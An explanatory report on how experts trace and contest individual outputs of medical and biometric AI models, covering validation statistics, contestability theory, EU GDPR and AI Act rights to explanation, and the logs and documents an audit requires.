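# Explaining and contesting automated decisions in medicine and biometrics: what experts need to audit a model

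## What it means to trace and refute an algorithm's output

Hospitals use machine-learning models to read scans, estimate risks and sort patients by urgency. Police forces use biometric systems to compare a face or a fingerprint with stored records. In both fields, a model returns an *output* for one case (a score, a label, a match, a recommendation), and a person usually decides what to do with it. Auditing a model means checking it, or one of its outputs, against evidence the model did not supply, and documenting the check. An auditor examining a single disputed output has to *trace* it by establishing which inputs, model version, threshold and human steps led to the decision. If the output is wrong, the auditor also has to *refute* it with evidence about this case that is strong enough to set it aside.

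### A disputed chest X-ray

Suppose a model gives a patient's chest X-ray a score of 0.81 for pneumonia. The hospital's *decision threshold*, the score above which it treats an output as positive, is 0.50, so it treats this X-ray as positive. The radiologist sees what she takes for an old scar on the X-ray and thinks the output is wrong.

The score of 0.81 means an 81% chance of pneumonia only if somebody has checked that about 81 in 100 patients with such scores really had the disease. She can use the model's record on other patients. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease for whom the model returns a positive output. *Specificity* is the share of people without it for whom the output is negative. *Positive predictive value* is the share of positive outputs that are right, and it bears most directly on her doubt.

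In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) measured all of these for a product on the European market, at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50. They studied 940 adults at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria who had had both a chest X-ray and a CT scan. Radiologists who could not see the software's outputs identified findings on the CT, then judged whether they were visible on the X-ray. One such finding was consolidation, the clouding of lung tissue that pneumonia, among other conditions, typically produces. The software detected 133 of the 172 patients with visible consolidation, a sensitivity of 77%. It gave a negative output for 627 of the 768 patients without visible consolidation, a specificity of 82%. The remaining 141 were false positives, so only 133 of the 274 positive outputs were correct, a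 positive predictive value of 49%.

That last figure depends heavily on how common the disease is among the patients tested:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the sensitivity and specificity above, the positive predictive value is 49% at a prevalence of 18.3% (172 of 940) but only 18% at a prevalence of 5%. In the study, prevalence ranged from 4.7% at one hospital to 27.8% at another. The positive predictive value for consolidation ranged more widely, from 7% to 72%, because sensitivity and specificity also differed between hospitals. The 49% a radiologist cites may therefore be an average that is far off for her own patients.

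A radiologist's doubt about a program's output is reasonable, but it can be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* compared a program with two young radiologists on 500 films. The program had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 63.9%; the radiologists had sensitivities of 81% and 83% and specificities of 93% and 96%. With error rates like these, the most common disagreement is a positive output that a human reader rejects. Either may be wrong, since the program had low specificity and the radiologists missed nearly a fifth of the findings.

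### Justification, recourse and contestability

People often confuse three questions: whether a hospital should use a model at all, what a patient could do to get a different result, and whether a particular output was wrong.

*Justification* concerns the use of a model on a whole population. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that developers and the institutions that use the model must show that it is reliable, and that laypeople should not have to do the statistics themselves. Reliability has to be shown again when the population changes. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested a tool built for adults on 958 chest x-rays of children, using the thresholds recommended for adults. Of 309 positive outputs, 175 were correct. A hospital needs this figure before it uses the tool on children, but parents cannot use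 it to determine whether their own child's positive output is correct.

*Recourse* is advice on how to get a different output in the future. It assumes the present output is correct, so nobody has to prove an error, and it leaves the person to make the change. It usually takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Recourse hardly makes sense for the patient with the 0.81 score, because saying that a clearer lung would have brought the score under 0.50 only describes a healthy patient.

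*Contestability* concerns challenging a past decision that one suspects is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the same distinction between recourse and contestability, and also rank the grounds for a challenge by how strongly they support overturning the decision. The person affected has to find the error. Huang and Grote call this setting adversarial, since an institution that helps a patient find its mistake may lose trust or face a liability claim. The patient can also bear the burden of proof in court. According to *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, a patient who brings a fault-based claim under national liability rules must prove damage, fault and causality.

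The same explanation can be used to seek recourse or to contest a decision, with very different results. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue and rates a vegan patient, Yaojun, as high-risk. The hospital tells him that the rating would have been different if he were not vegan. As recourse, this amounts to dietary advice. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. The usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue, iron deficiency, does not apply to him, and a diet richer in iron could harm him. If he contests the rating, he can use the explanation to identify the pattern the model relied on, but the evidence that this pattern fails in his case comes from his medical history.

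In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using counterfactuals to help people contest decisions without anyone having to open up the model. Huang and Grote are more doubtful. Advice on recourse has to pick features that a person can change. A complaint of discrimination needs features that should not have affected the decision, such as race or age, and people mostly cannot change those. An institution that chooses which counterfactual to provide can also choose one that gives no grounds for complaint.

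Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and they define contestability by the first, lower standard. In the X-ray case, the radiologist's own reading, together with a positive predictive value of around one half, is enough to justify a second look but does not refute the output. A CT scan that shows no consolidation at the spot in question would come close to refuting it, provided the scan follows soon after the X-ray. Basar and colleagues accepted a CT as evidence on consolidation only within two days of the X-ray, because the finding changes quickly.

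Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that no human stands between the output and the decision. In medicine a clinician usually does, so both the output and her use of it can be contested. She may misuse a correct score or make up for a bad one. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) take contestability to mean that both pathologists and patients can inspect, challenge, override or appeal an output. In their example, a pathologist overrides a suggested cancer grade and records the disagreement in the report, which triggers a review. Contesting an output is far easier for the pathologist than for the patient, because she can act on her own reading, while a patient who hears about the output a month later has to persuade somebody else.

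### Effective contestability

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that a hospital has explained a diagnosis well enough when the patient could mount an informed challenge to it. They start from the right to contest certain automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and argue that this right is worth having only if it lets patients contest a decision effectively, rather than just say "I disagree". From this they derive thirteen items of information, in four groups, that a patient would need.

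| What the patient may contest | What the patient must be able to find out | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Types of data used; their sources | Whether the model used only the film, or also age and blood results from the patient record |
| Bias | The training data; who labelled them; which tests for bias the system underwent | Whether the training films included patients like this one, and who decided which films showed pneumonia |
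| Performance | The measured performance; how testers measured it; the key indicators behind the diagnosis; the alternatives and their probabilities; what would reopen the diagnosis | Sensitivity and specificity, and the patients behind them; the area of lung that drove the score; a scar as a rival reading; a CT as a reason to reconsider |
| Division of labour | The system's part; the clinicians' part; who is legally responsible | Whether the radiologist read the film before or after she saw the 0.81, and who answers for the report |

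Each group protects the patient's interest in privacy, freedom from discrimination, or safety from harm, which is why Ploug and Holm begin with the patient. Earlier work on "contestability by design" began with expert users. It proposed tools that let professionals question a system, trace its decisions in detail and log their disagreements, so that developers could improve it. This happens before the system affects a particular patient, and it does not settle what the patient may demand afterwards.

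A list of requirements that starts from the clinician's needs predictably leaves out some of the patient's. The radiologist wants to know whether there is pneumonia, and is less concerned with whether the hospital should have fed the patient's records into the model. She also knows that a model was involved, which the patient may not. Ploug and Holm conclude that clinicians have a duty to tell patients whenever they have used a system's advice. The other items can wait until a patient asks, but developers and hospitals must be able to produce them, and hospitals must train staff to explain them. The most awkward gap is that the fourth group also covers the clinician's own part in the decision. If she deferred to the model's 0.81 against her better judgment, the patient has a complaint about her that she is unlikely to raise.

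Some evidence suggests that patients want this kind of power. In the focus groups of *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, participants asked to be able to dispute and correct an algorithm's recommendation, and were uneasy about relying on one whose rationale they could not evaluate. Ploug and Holm's case is an ethical argument that has not been tested in a trial, so it remains unclear whether thirteen items would enable a patient to win a justified challenge.

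The proposal has weaknesses even in theory. Ploug and Holm say that it requires very little transparency about the model's inner workings and therefore does not reduce performance. This is true of most of the list, but not of "key indicators". When a model takes in a whole image, someone has to work out which parts of the image mattered, and the method they use may give the wrong answer. The list also omits the model version and the threshold in force, and without these nobody can reconstruct how the 0.81 became a positive result. Finally, the proposal covers only health care, where everyone is supposed to act in the patient's interest. Ploug and Holm accept that the requirements could reasonably be stricter where interests conflict, as in criminal law. Interests conflict in this way when the police arrest someone after a face match.

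### Tracing a decision and explaining a model

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) adds how and why people created the system. Singh, Cobbe and Norval call a related idea "decision provenance", which *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises as the view that accountability requires following data across technical and organisational boundaries, not just inspecting the model. Explaining a model's internal computation is the narrower task of finding out why a particular input produced a particular score.

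In the X-ray case, a trace can refute the output even if nobody can explain what went on inside the model. Suppose the hospital's logs show that the model scored a file belonging to another patient with a similar name. The output is then invalid as a statement about this patient. If the logs instead show that a threshold meant for adults was applied to a nine-year-old, the trace only justifies a review, since the score might still be right.

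An engineer might run the film through the model again and show convincingly that a patch in the lower right lung produced the high score. However, the hospital may have updated the software since, and kept no record of which version ran that day or whether the radiologist had seen the output when she wrote her report. In that case, the explanation may be true of the model on the engineer's machine, but it does not establish why the patient was given antibiotics.

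Kroll (2018) would do without the engineer. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, he argues that people can understand a system through its design, goals, inputs, outputs and outcomes, and that explanations of mechanism risk becoming "just-so" stories that make a faulty construct seem credible. He recommends rigorous testing and openness about the assumptions behind a system. This works well for justifying a system but is less useful to the patient with the 0.81, who needs to know what happened in one case. Kroll doubts that an individual right to explanation would help.

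A complete trace does not show whether the output was right or wrong. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that nothing in a traced record settles that question. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) requires that a reader can use a good decision record to explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it, but he does not require the decision to be correct. Contesting a decision still depends on the record, since nobody can contest a rule or an input that was not recorded. The record can also be false, and Brandes found that a false record passes all the automatic checks he built. For the X-ray, the evidence to refute the output has to come from outside both the log and the model, from a CT, a laboratory test or the later course of the illness.

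### Who can see what

The evidence for this is split among parties with different interests. The *provider*, which supplies the system, knows the training data, the labels and its own test results, but rarely learns what happened to a given patient. The *deployer*, EU law's term for the hospital or police force using the system, can record which version ran, at what threshold, and who opened the output, but may lack basic data such as the underlying scores. Basar and colleagues, most of whom work at the hospitals they studied, had only positive or negative outputs and boxes drawn on the films, so they could not test other thresholds. An auditor with the same material could not tell a score of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

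The clinician, or the forensic examiner in a biometric case, is best placed to refute an output because she can see the film or the two faces and get more evidence, though she may know little about how the output was produced. The patient or the matched person sees the least of the system and may not even know one was used. But he may have the deciding fact, such as Yaojun's thalassaemia, or proof that he was in another city on the day of the crime.

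According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, which lets regulators verify whether a system ran as intended. But the logs come from the organisations under scrutiny. Zhao and colleagues, whose work Brandes relies on, showed that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing from it. Regulators therefore need a second source to check whether an intact log is also complete.

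## Who has a legal right to an explanation and to a challenge

How much a patient or a person matched by a biometric system can find out about the system depends largely on what the law lets them demand. Two EU laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a hospital scan, this is normally the hospital. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds the providers and deployers of AI systems. The GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision only if a machine made it more or less alone. The AI Act's right to an explanation also covers decisions in which a human took part, but it applies only to listed uses, which exclude most diagnostic software.

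### Decisions a machine takes alone

An auditor can work through Article 22 of the GDPR in four steps.

1. Is there a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on the person or affects him in a similarly significant way? If there is none, Article 22 does not apply.
2. If there is, the controller needs one of three grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.
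3. Where the ground is contract or consent, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express his point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must lay down suitable safeguards, and Article 22 does not list them.
4. If the decision rests on health data, or on biometric data used to identify someone, the controller also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

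The fourth step is strict because Article 22 does not accept the GDPR exception under which hospitals usually process health data. That exception covers diagnosis and care and does not require explicit consent. A hospital may therefore be allowed to run a model on a patient's scan but not to base a decision solely on its output.

Most disputes will be about the word "solely" in the first step. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency calculated a loan applicant's score and only supplied it to the bank, which refused the loan. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision, provided the bank drew strongly on it. If the Court had ruled otherwise, the bank would have had to give the applicant an explanation it did not have, while the agency, which knew how the score was calculated, would not have had to explain anything to her.

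In *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, interprets Article 22 of the GDPR as now also covering a fully automated part of a larger decision if that part plays a determining role. But it expects many decisions that combine automated and human steps to remain outside Article 22. For example, when a public body uses an algorithm to select people for a fraud investigation and officials then investigate them, the officials' work normally takes the case out of Article 22.

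### What the controller has to explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people the information they need to challenge an automated decision. It entitles them to know that automated decision-making took place and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019. The authority enforcing the ruling decided the company had done enough, and she went to court again.

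The second court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. Someone with this material could recalculate her score and see whether the company had treated her like everyone else.

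The Court of Justice instead held that the person can require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to contest a decision. The complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

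The words "actually applied" matter because the woman had received a good score but was still refused, and the Court held that the company must explain the difference. By the same reasoning, a hospital could not answer a patient with a general leaflet about its software, or with an account of this year's version if last year's version produced his result.

The suggestion about changed data is more troubling. It describes a counterfactual explanation, and Huang and Grote warn that the institution can select one that suits itself. The woman also has no easy way to check it. The Austrian court had worried that a controller nobody can check could supply false information. The Court of Justice noted that people can verify their input data under the general right of access in Article 15, but it did not give them a general right to the material needed to recalculate a score.

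A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must submit that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of this weighing in advance. If a hospital says its supplier's method is proprietary, the auditor should therefore ask whether the hospital has submitted the method to the authority.

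Under the judgment, the patient receives an account that he can understand. An expert who wants to test that account also needs the formula, the values and the comparison cases, and may have to go through a regulator or a court to get them. The judgment does not stop a controller from providing both the account and this material.

### A scan with a human reader

The radiologist with the 0.81 X-ray looks at the film, considers the old scar and writes a report. She makes the decision to treat, so it is not based solely on automated processing. The patient therefore cannot use Article 22 to contest it. On AlgoSoc's reading of *SCHUFA*, he also has no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), because that right depends on the same conditions as Article 22.

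The patient keeps the ordinary right of access. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court treated a credit profile the company had generated as personal data that the woman could ask to see. A score attached to a patient's name is hard to distinguish from such a profile. He can ask for the film, the 0.81 score and the report, and can have inaccurate data corrected, even if nobody has to explain to him how the model reached its score.

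A decision can fall under Article 22 even when a radiologist signs the report. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and makes more than a token gesture. If a hospital let software issue reports on films it scores as normal, with no radiologist opening them, those decisions would be solely automated on any reading. The answer is less clear if a radiologist confirms each output within a few seconds. This resembles *SCHUFA*, since the score determines the result and the human passes it on. But *SCHUFA* involved two companies, one of which could not explain the other's score, while in a hospital both steps take place in one organisation. It is uncertain how far a court would apply the same reasoning there.

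How the radiologist handles wrong outputs is better evidence of whether she defers to the software than how often she agrees with it. She may read every film first and agree often because the model is good. But if the software produced as many false positives as Basar and colleagues found, and she almost never overruled a positive output, she would probably not be reading independently. An auditor should also find out whether she opened the film, whether she recorded her own reading before she saw the output, and whether the hospital allowed her to overrule the software.

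A patient may have a right to contest under the GDPR if the radiologist ignored the film, but probably not if the radiologist looked carefully and was misled by the score. This is rather perverse, because the model's output was just as wrong in both cases. The second patient must rely on medical law and the hospital's complaints procedure.

### An automated queue and a refused benefit

Suppose software in an emergency department assigns each arriving patient a priority from his symptoms and vital signs, and nobody reviews the priority. A man with a heart attack receives a low priority and waits five hours. The data protection authorities' guidelines give access to health services as an example of a significant effect, so Article 22 very probably applies. The hospital then needs a legal ground for letting the software decide. An unconscious patient cannot give explicit consent, and a contract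 would not be enough for health data, so in practice the hospital needs a law that authorises automated triage in the public interest. If no such law exists, the man can object that the hospital should not have let the software decide, without first proving that the priority was wrong.

If a nurse assesses each patient and can move them up the queue, the decision falls outside Article 22, unless she merely confirms the software's ranking.

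When an authority's software rejects an application for home care, a law will often authorise the automated decision. The applicant's right to challenge it then comes from the safeguards in that law, which may include an administrative appeal. The applicant can still demand an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) first and base the appeal on it. An auditor should therefore read the authorising law before relying on the three safeguards in Article 22, which by their wording apply only to decisions based on contract or consent.

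The GDPR does not cover police work on criminal offences. A separate directive does, so a person whom the police match by facial recognition must first look to that directive for their rights.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation even when a decision is not solely automated, so a radiologist's involvement would not defeat a claim. The European Commission's *Article 86* reproduces the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026. The right applies when a deployer takes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

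This corresponds closely to the division of labour in Ploug and Holm's list. However, Article 86 gives no right to contest the decision or to have another human review it. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR for decisions that fall outside Article 22. According to AlgoSoc, its main practical value is that a person can go straight to the decision-maker without starting legal proceedings.

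Coverage then depends on Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, all of which fall under Article 86 except critical infrastructure. Few of them concern medicine. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists several, including risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, the dispatch of emergency services, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Another entry covers public authorities' assessments of eligibility for benefits and services, including health care. According to the European Commission, this entry includes software that invites people to a mammogram and evaluates whether they are eligible, but generally not software that only identifies people in need of preventive care.

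Annex III also lists biometric systems, except those whose only purpose is to verify that someone is who he claims to be. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions, under which biometric identification compares a person with many others in a database and biometric verification compares him with one earlier record of himself. A person whom a camera picks out of a crowd can therefore fall under Article 86, but a patient whom a fingerprint reader fails to recognise at a pharmacy terminal normally cannot.

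Diagnostic software mostly becomes high-risk by another route. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the product laws in Annex I, and if those laws require an outside body to assess it. Annex I includes the EU's medical device laws, but Article 86 refers only to Annex III. The patient with the disputed X-ray therefore has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the software's part in his diagnosis, even though the software is subject to the strictest duties.

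The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, expressly recognises that some products fall under both annexes. Triage software that is also a medical device is an obvious example. According to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat an entire complex system as high-risk if one of its modules serves a use in Annex III. If an X-ray product also ranks emergency patients, a patient could try to rely on this to demand an explanation. That would be a new argument, because the guidelines concern how systems are classified and do not settle who may demand an explanation.

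A provider can also argue that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. AlgoSoc warns that providers could use these exemptions to avoid giving explanations. The warning applies less to medicine, because the Act denies the exemptions to any Annex III system that profiles people, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's health. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons, and national authorities can ask for them.

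### When the AI Act applies

Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The dates below come from its text and from the consolidated provisions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original list of prohibited practices |
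| 2 August 2025 | Rules on assessment bodies, general-purpose models and governance, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
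| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, such as biometrics and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I systems, such as most diagnostic software |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of existing high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Compliance of AI components that entered the EU's large border and security databases before August 2027 |

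The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has no date of its own, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. Stanciu's *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (2025) gave that date before the amendment, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date has not moved. The law firm White & Case stresses in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the deferral is limited to Chapter III, but it does not discuss Article 86.

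A deployer that receives a request today still has two possible replies. The first is that no system is "high-risk" yet, because the rule that gives Annex III systems that status is in the postponed chapter. This is not very convincing, because Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by referring to a list that is already public.

The second reply, based on Article 111(2), is stronger. If a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the Act covers its "operators", including deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. For Annex III systems the date is December 2027, so every such system now in use predates the rules. Taken literally, the provision therefore exempts their deployers from Article 86 as well. One can answer that the European Union justified this grace period on the ground that providers need time to comply, and that a hospital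 can explain a decision without redesigning anything. But the wording favours the deployer, and until a court rules on it, a challenge should not rest on Article 86 alone.

The grace period could also last a long time, because it applies to a system's type and model and depends on when the first unit went on the market. A private clinic that buys triage software in 2029 may be exempt from the Act's duties if the supplier sold the first copy in 2025 and has not significantly changed the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. An auditor needs the date of first sale and the history of design changes to determine which rules apply.

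People may also not know that a system was involved in a decision about them. The AI Act will require deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them, but this duty is in the postponed chapter. Until that chapter applies, a patient whom software ranked with a nurse's help may learn about the software only by accident.

### Changes still under discussion

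The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a package that would also amend the GDPR, including Article 22. The GDPR proposal restates Article 22's general prohibition as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It also allows a decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This would help lenders and private insurers more than hospitals, which still need a special ground for health data. In its alert on the AI Omnibus, White & Case described the GDPR amendments as still under negotiation, and the consultancy usd expects agreement in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). For now, the existing Article 22 and the two judgments on it still apply.

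Medical devices are currently in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, where the high-risk duties apply directly. In December 2025, as part of a reform of the device rules, the Commission proposed moving them to Section B, where the Act leaves nearly all of these duties to the product laws. The AI Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A.

It did make a smaller change, which requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws in Section A already give equivalent protection and lets it limit certain AI Act duties in those cases. Those duties include record-keeping and transparency towards deployers, which an audit of diagnostic software depends on. Neither change would give the patient with the X-ray a right to an explanation.

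### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", a test that EU lawyers take from guidelines and case law rather than from the statute. For ordinary personal data, such as a loan applicant's, the Act removes the general prohibition and allows significant automated decisions much more freely than the EU does, as long as the controller informs people, lets them make representations, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the decision. For health data and biometric data used to identify people, it keeps restrictions close to the EU's, so a British patient triaged by software without human review is in much the same position as a French one.

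US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision or to a human review of it. Their rights depend on the sector. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, whether or not it used a model. Patients can obtain copies of their medical records, which may contain a model's output but need not explain it. Welfare recipients have a constitutional right to due process, and the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that they must receive a hearing before their payments stop. Health insurers must follow separate rules on refusals and appeals. An American patient who wants to know why software scored his X-ray at 0.81 has no federal right equivalent to Article 15(1)(h), and will usually have to persuade the hospital to explain or sue it.

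## The documents and logs an audit needs

A right to an explanation is of little use without a record of what happened. An auditor needs documents that describe the model, most of which the provider writes before the first sale, and a record of the disputed output. The hospital has to save that record when the output appears, because the software, its settings and the patient's file may change afterwards.

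### What belongs in the audit file

| Item | What the auditor can check with it | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Whether the provider meant the model for this kind of patient and question | Provider |
| Training population | Whether the model learned from patients like this one | Provider |
| Definition of the label | What the score actually predicts | Provider |
| Validation results by subgroup | Whether a good overall figure hides poor results in this patient's group | Provider |
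| Threshold, and who set it | Why this score became a positive or negative output | Provider for the default, hospital for any change |
| Model version | Whether a re-run today tests the same model | Both |
| Exact input | Whether the software received the right file, complete and uncompressed | Hospital |
| Output as displayed | What the clinician was reacting to | Hospital |
| Time | Which version and settings were in force, and whether the clinician had already read the film | Hospital |
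| Clinician's action | Whether the output affected the decision | Hospital |

An audit needs the definition of the label, which is easy to overlook. A model for "pneumonia" may have been trained on labels from CT scans, radiologists' reports or billing codes. If the labels came from billing codes, the model predicts which patients a hospital bills for pneumonia. An audit also needs to know how the test defined a correct output. In Basar and colleagues' study, a negative output counted as correct if the patient's consolidation showed only on the CT. That is a fair test of software that reads X-rays, but it counts some patients who had the disease as correct negatives.

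Innani and colleagues report that the oncology society ESMO convened a panel of 37 experts on cancer biomarkers. The panel classed ground truth (the evidence that establishes the correct answer), performance and generalisability as essential requirements for AI-based biomarkers, but only recommended explainability.

The output shown on screen can differ from the one stored in the database. If the threshold is 0.50 and the software rounds to two decimals, a score of 0.496 appears as 0.50, labeled "negative". A radiologist who took this for a malfunction and ignored the result would look careless to an auditor who saw only the database entry.

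A *model card* is a short standard document that covers the first four items and often the default threshold. In March 2020, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation published an early medical version, Model Facts, for its sepsis-detection model, Sepsis Watch. According to the institute's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, anyone may adapt the label, even commercially, so a hospital can fill one in for a model that came without it. A card describes one version of a model as of the date it was written and contains nothing about individual patients. Even a complete card can be wrong, so the auditor should ask for the test report behind each figure.

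### A missed cancer and a missing version number

In an invented case, a man has a chest X-ray in March. The software marks it negative for lung nodules, and the radiologist reports it as normal. Fourteen months later, a biopsy finds cancer at a spot where the March X-ray, in hindsight, shows a nodule. The hospital runs the X-ray through the software again and gets a score of 0.62, which is above the provider's threshold of 0.50. The output should have been positive, but the archive contains only the word "negative" from the first run.

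The model may have scored the film at 0.31 before the provider updated it. Or it may have scored the film at 0.62 all along, while the radiology department had temporarily raised the threshold to 0.70 because it was getting too many false alarms. The biopsy and the visible nodule are enough to show that the output was wrong, but not which of these happened. If nobody recorded the model version or the change of threshold, an auditor cannot trace the error.

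The hospital also needs this record to know which other patients to recall. If the department had raised the threshold, the hospital should find every film that scored between 0.50 and 0.70 while the higher threshold was in force, and have someone read it again. If the old version was at fault, every negative film from that version is in doubt, possibly at other hospitals too.

The original score would have largely settled the matter. A stored score of 0.62 would point to the threshold, while 0.31 would point to the older version or a different input file. But the score may be missing, as it was in Basar and colleagues' study. A hospital can prevent this by storing the score, threshold and version with every output, and by keeping a dated list of settings changes and who approved them.

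### What EU law makes providers and hospitals keep

The AI Act requires different documents for different readers. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before selling the system and keep that documentation up to date. It is meant for national authorities and *notified bodies*, the outside organisations that assess products. Article 11 doesn't give hospitals a right to see it.

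The hospital is entitled to instructions for use under Article 13. These must state the intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, the known circumstances that could reduce it, any changes the provider planned in advance, and how to collect and interpret the logs. Performance for specific groups and information about the training data are also important, but the provider has to report them only "when appropriate". Article 13 does not mention thresholds, but it requires the provider to supply, where applicable, information for interpreting outputs, and a hospital can argue that this includes the threshold.

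Article 12, the rule on automatic logging, requires remote biometric identification systems to log at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for medical software, whose logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. The provider has considerable room to decide which events those are. Neither provision names the score, the threshold or the model version, so a system could plausibly comply with Article 12 and still lack the records needed to explain the missed cancer.

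The minimum retention period for logs may also be too short. Under the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. In the invented case, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them eight months before the biopsy. Six months would be hard to defend as "appropriate" for software that looks for cancer, because a missed tumour can easily take longer than that to cause symptoms.

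Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Raising a threshold could count as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee the change in its original assessment and the change affects the system's compliance. An auditor who finds that a hospital has set its own threshold should therefore ask which settings the provider assessed.

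For most diagnostic software, these duties begin only in August 2028. Until then, auditors have to rely mainly on the EU's medical device regulations. According to non-binding guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, those regulations already require documentation of the software's architecture, data processing and risk management, and make each device traceable through the supply chain (MDCG, 2025). The AI Act adds traceability of how the system functions, and one set of technical documentation can serve both regimes.

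Under the medical device regulation, every device carries a unique identifier. The manufacturer must assign a new device identifier when a new or modified algorithm changes the device's performance. A minor fix changes only the production part of the identifier. A hospital that stores the full identifier with each output can usually tell later which version produced it.

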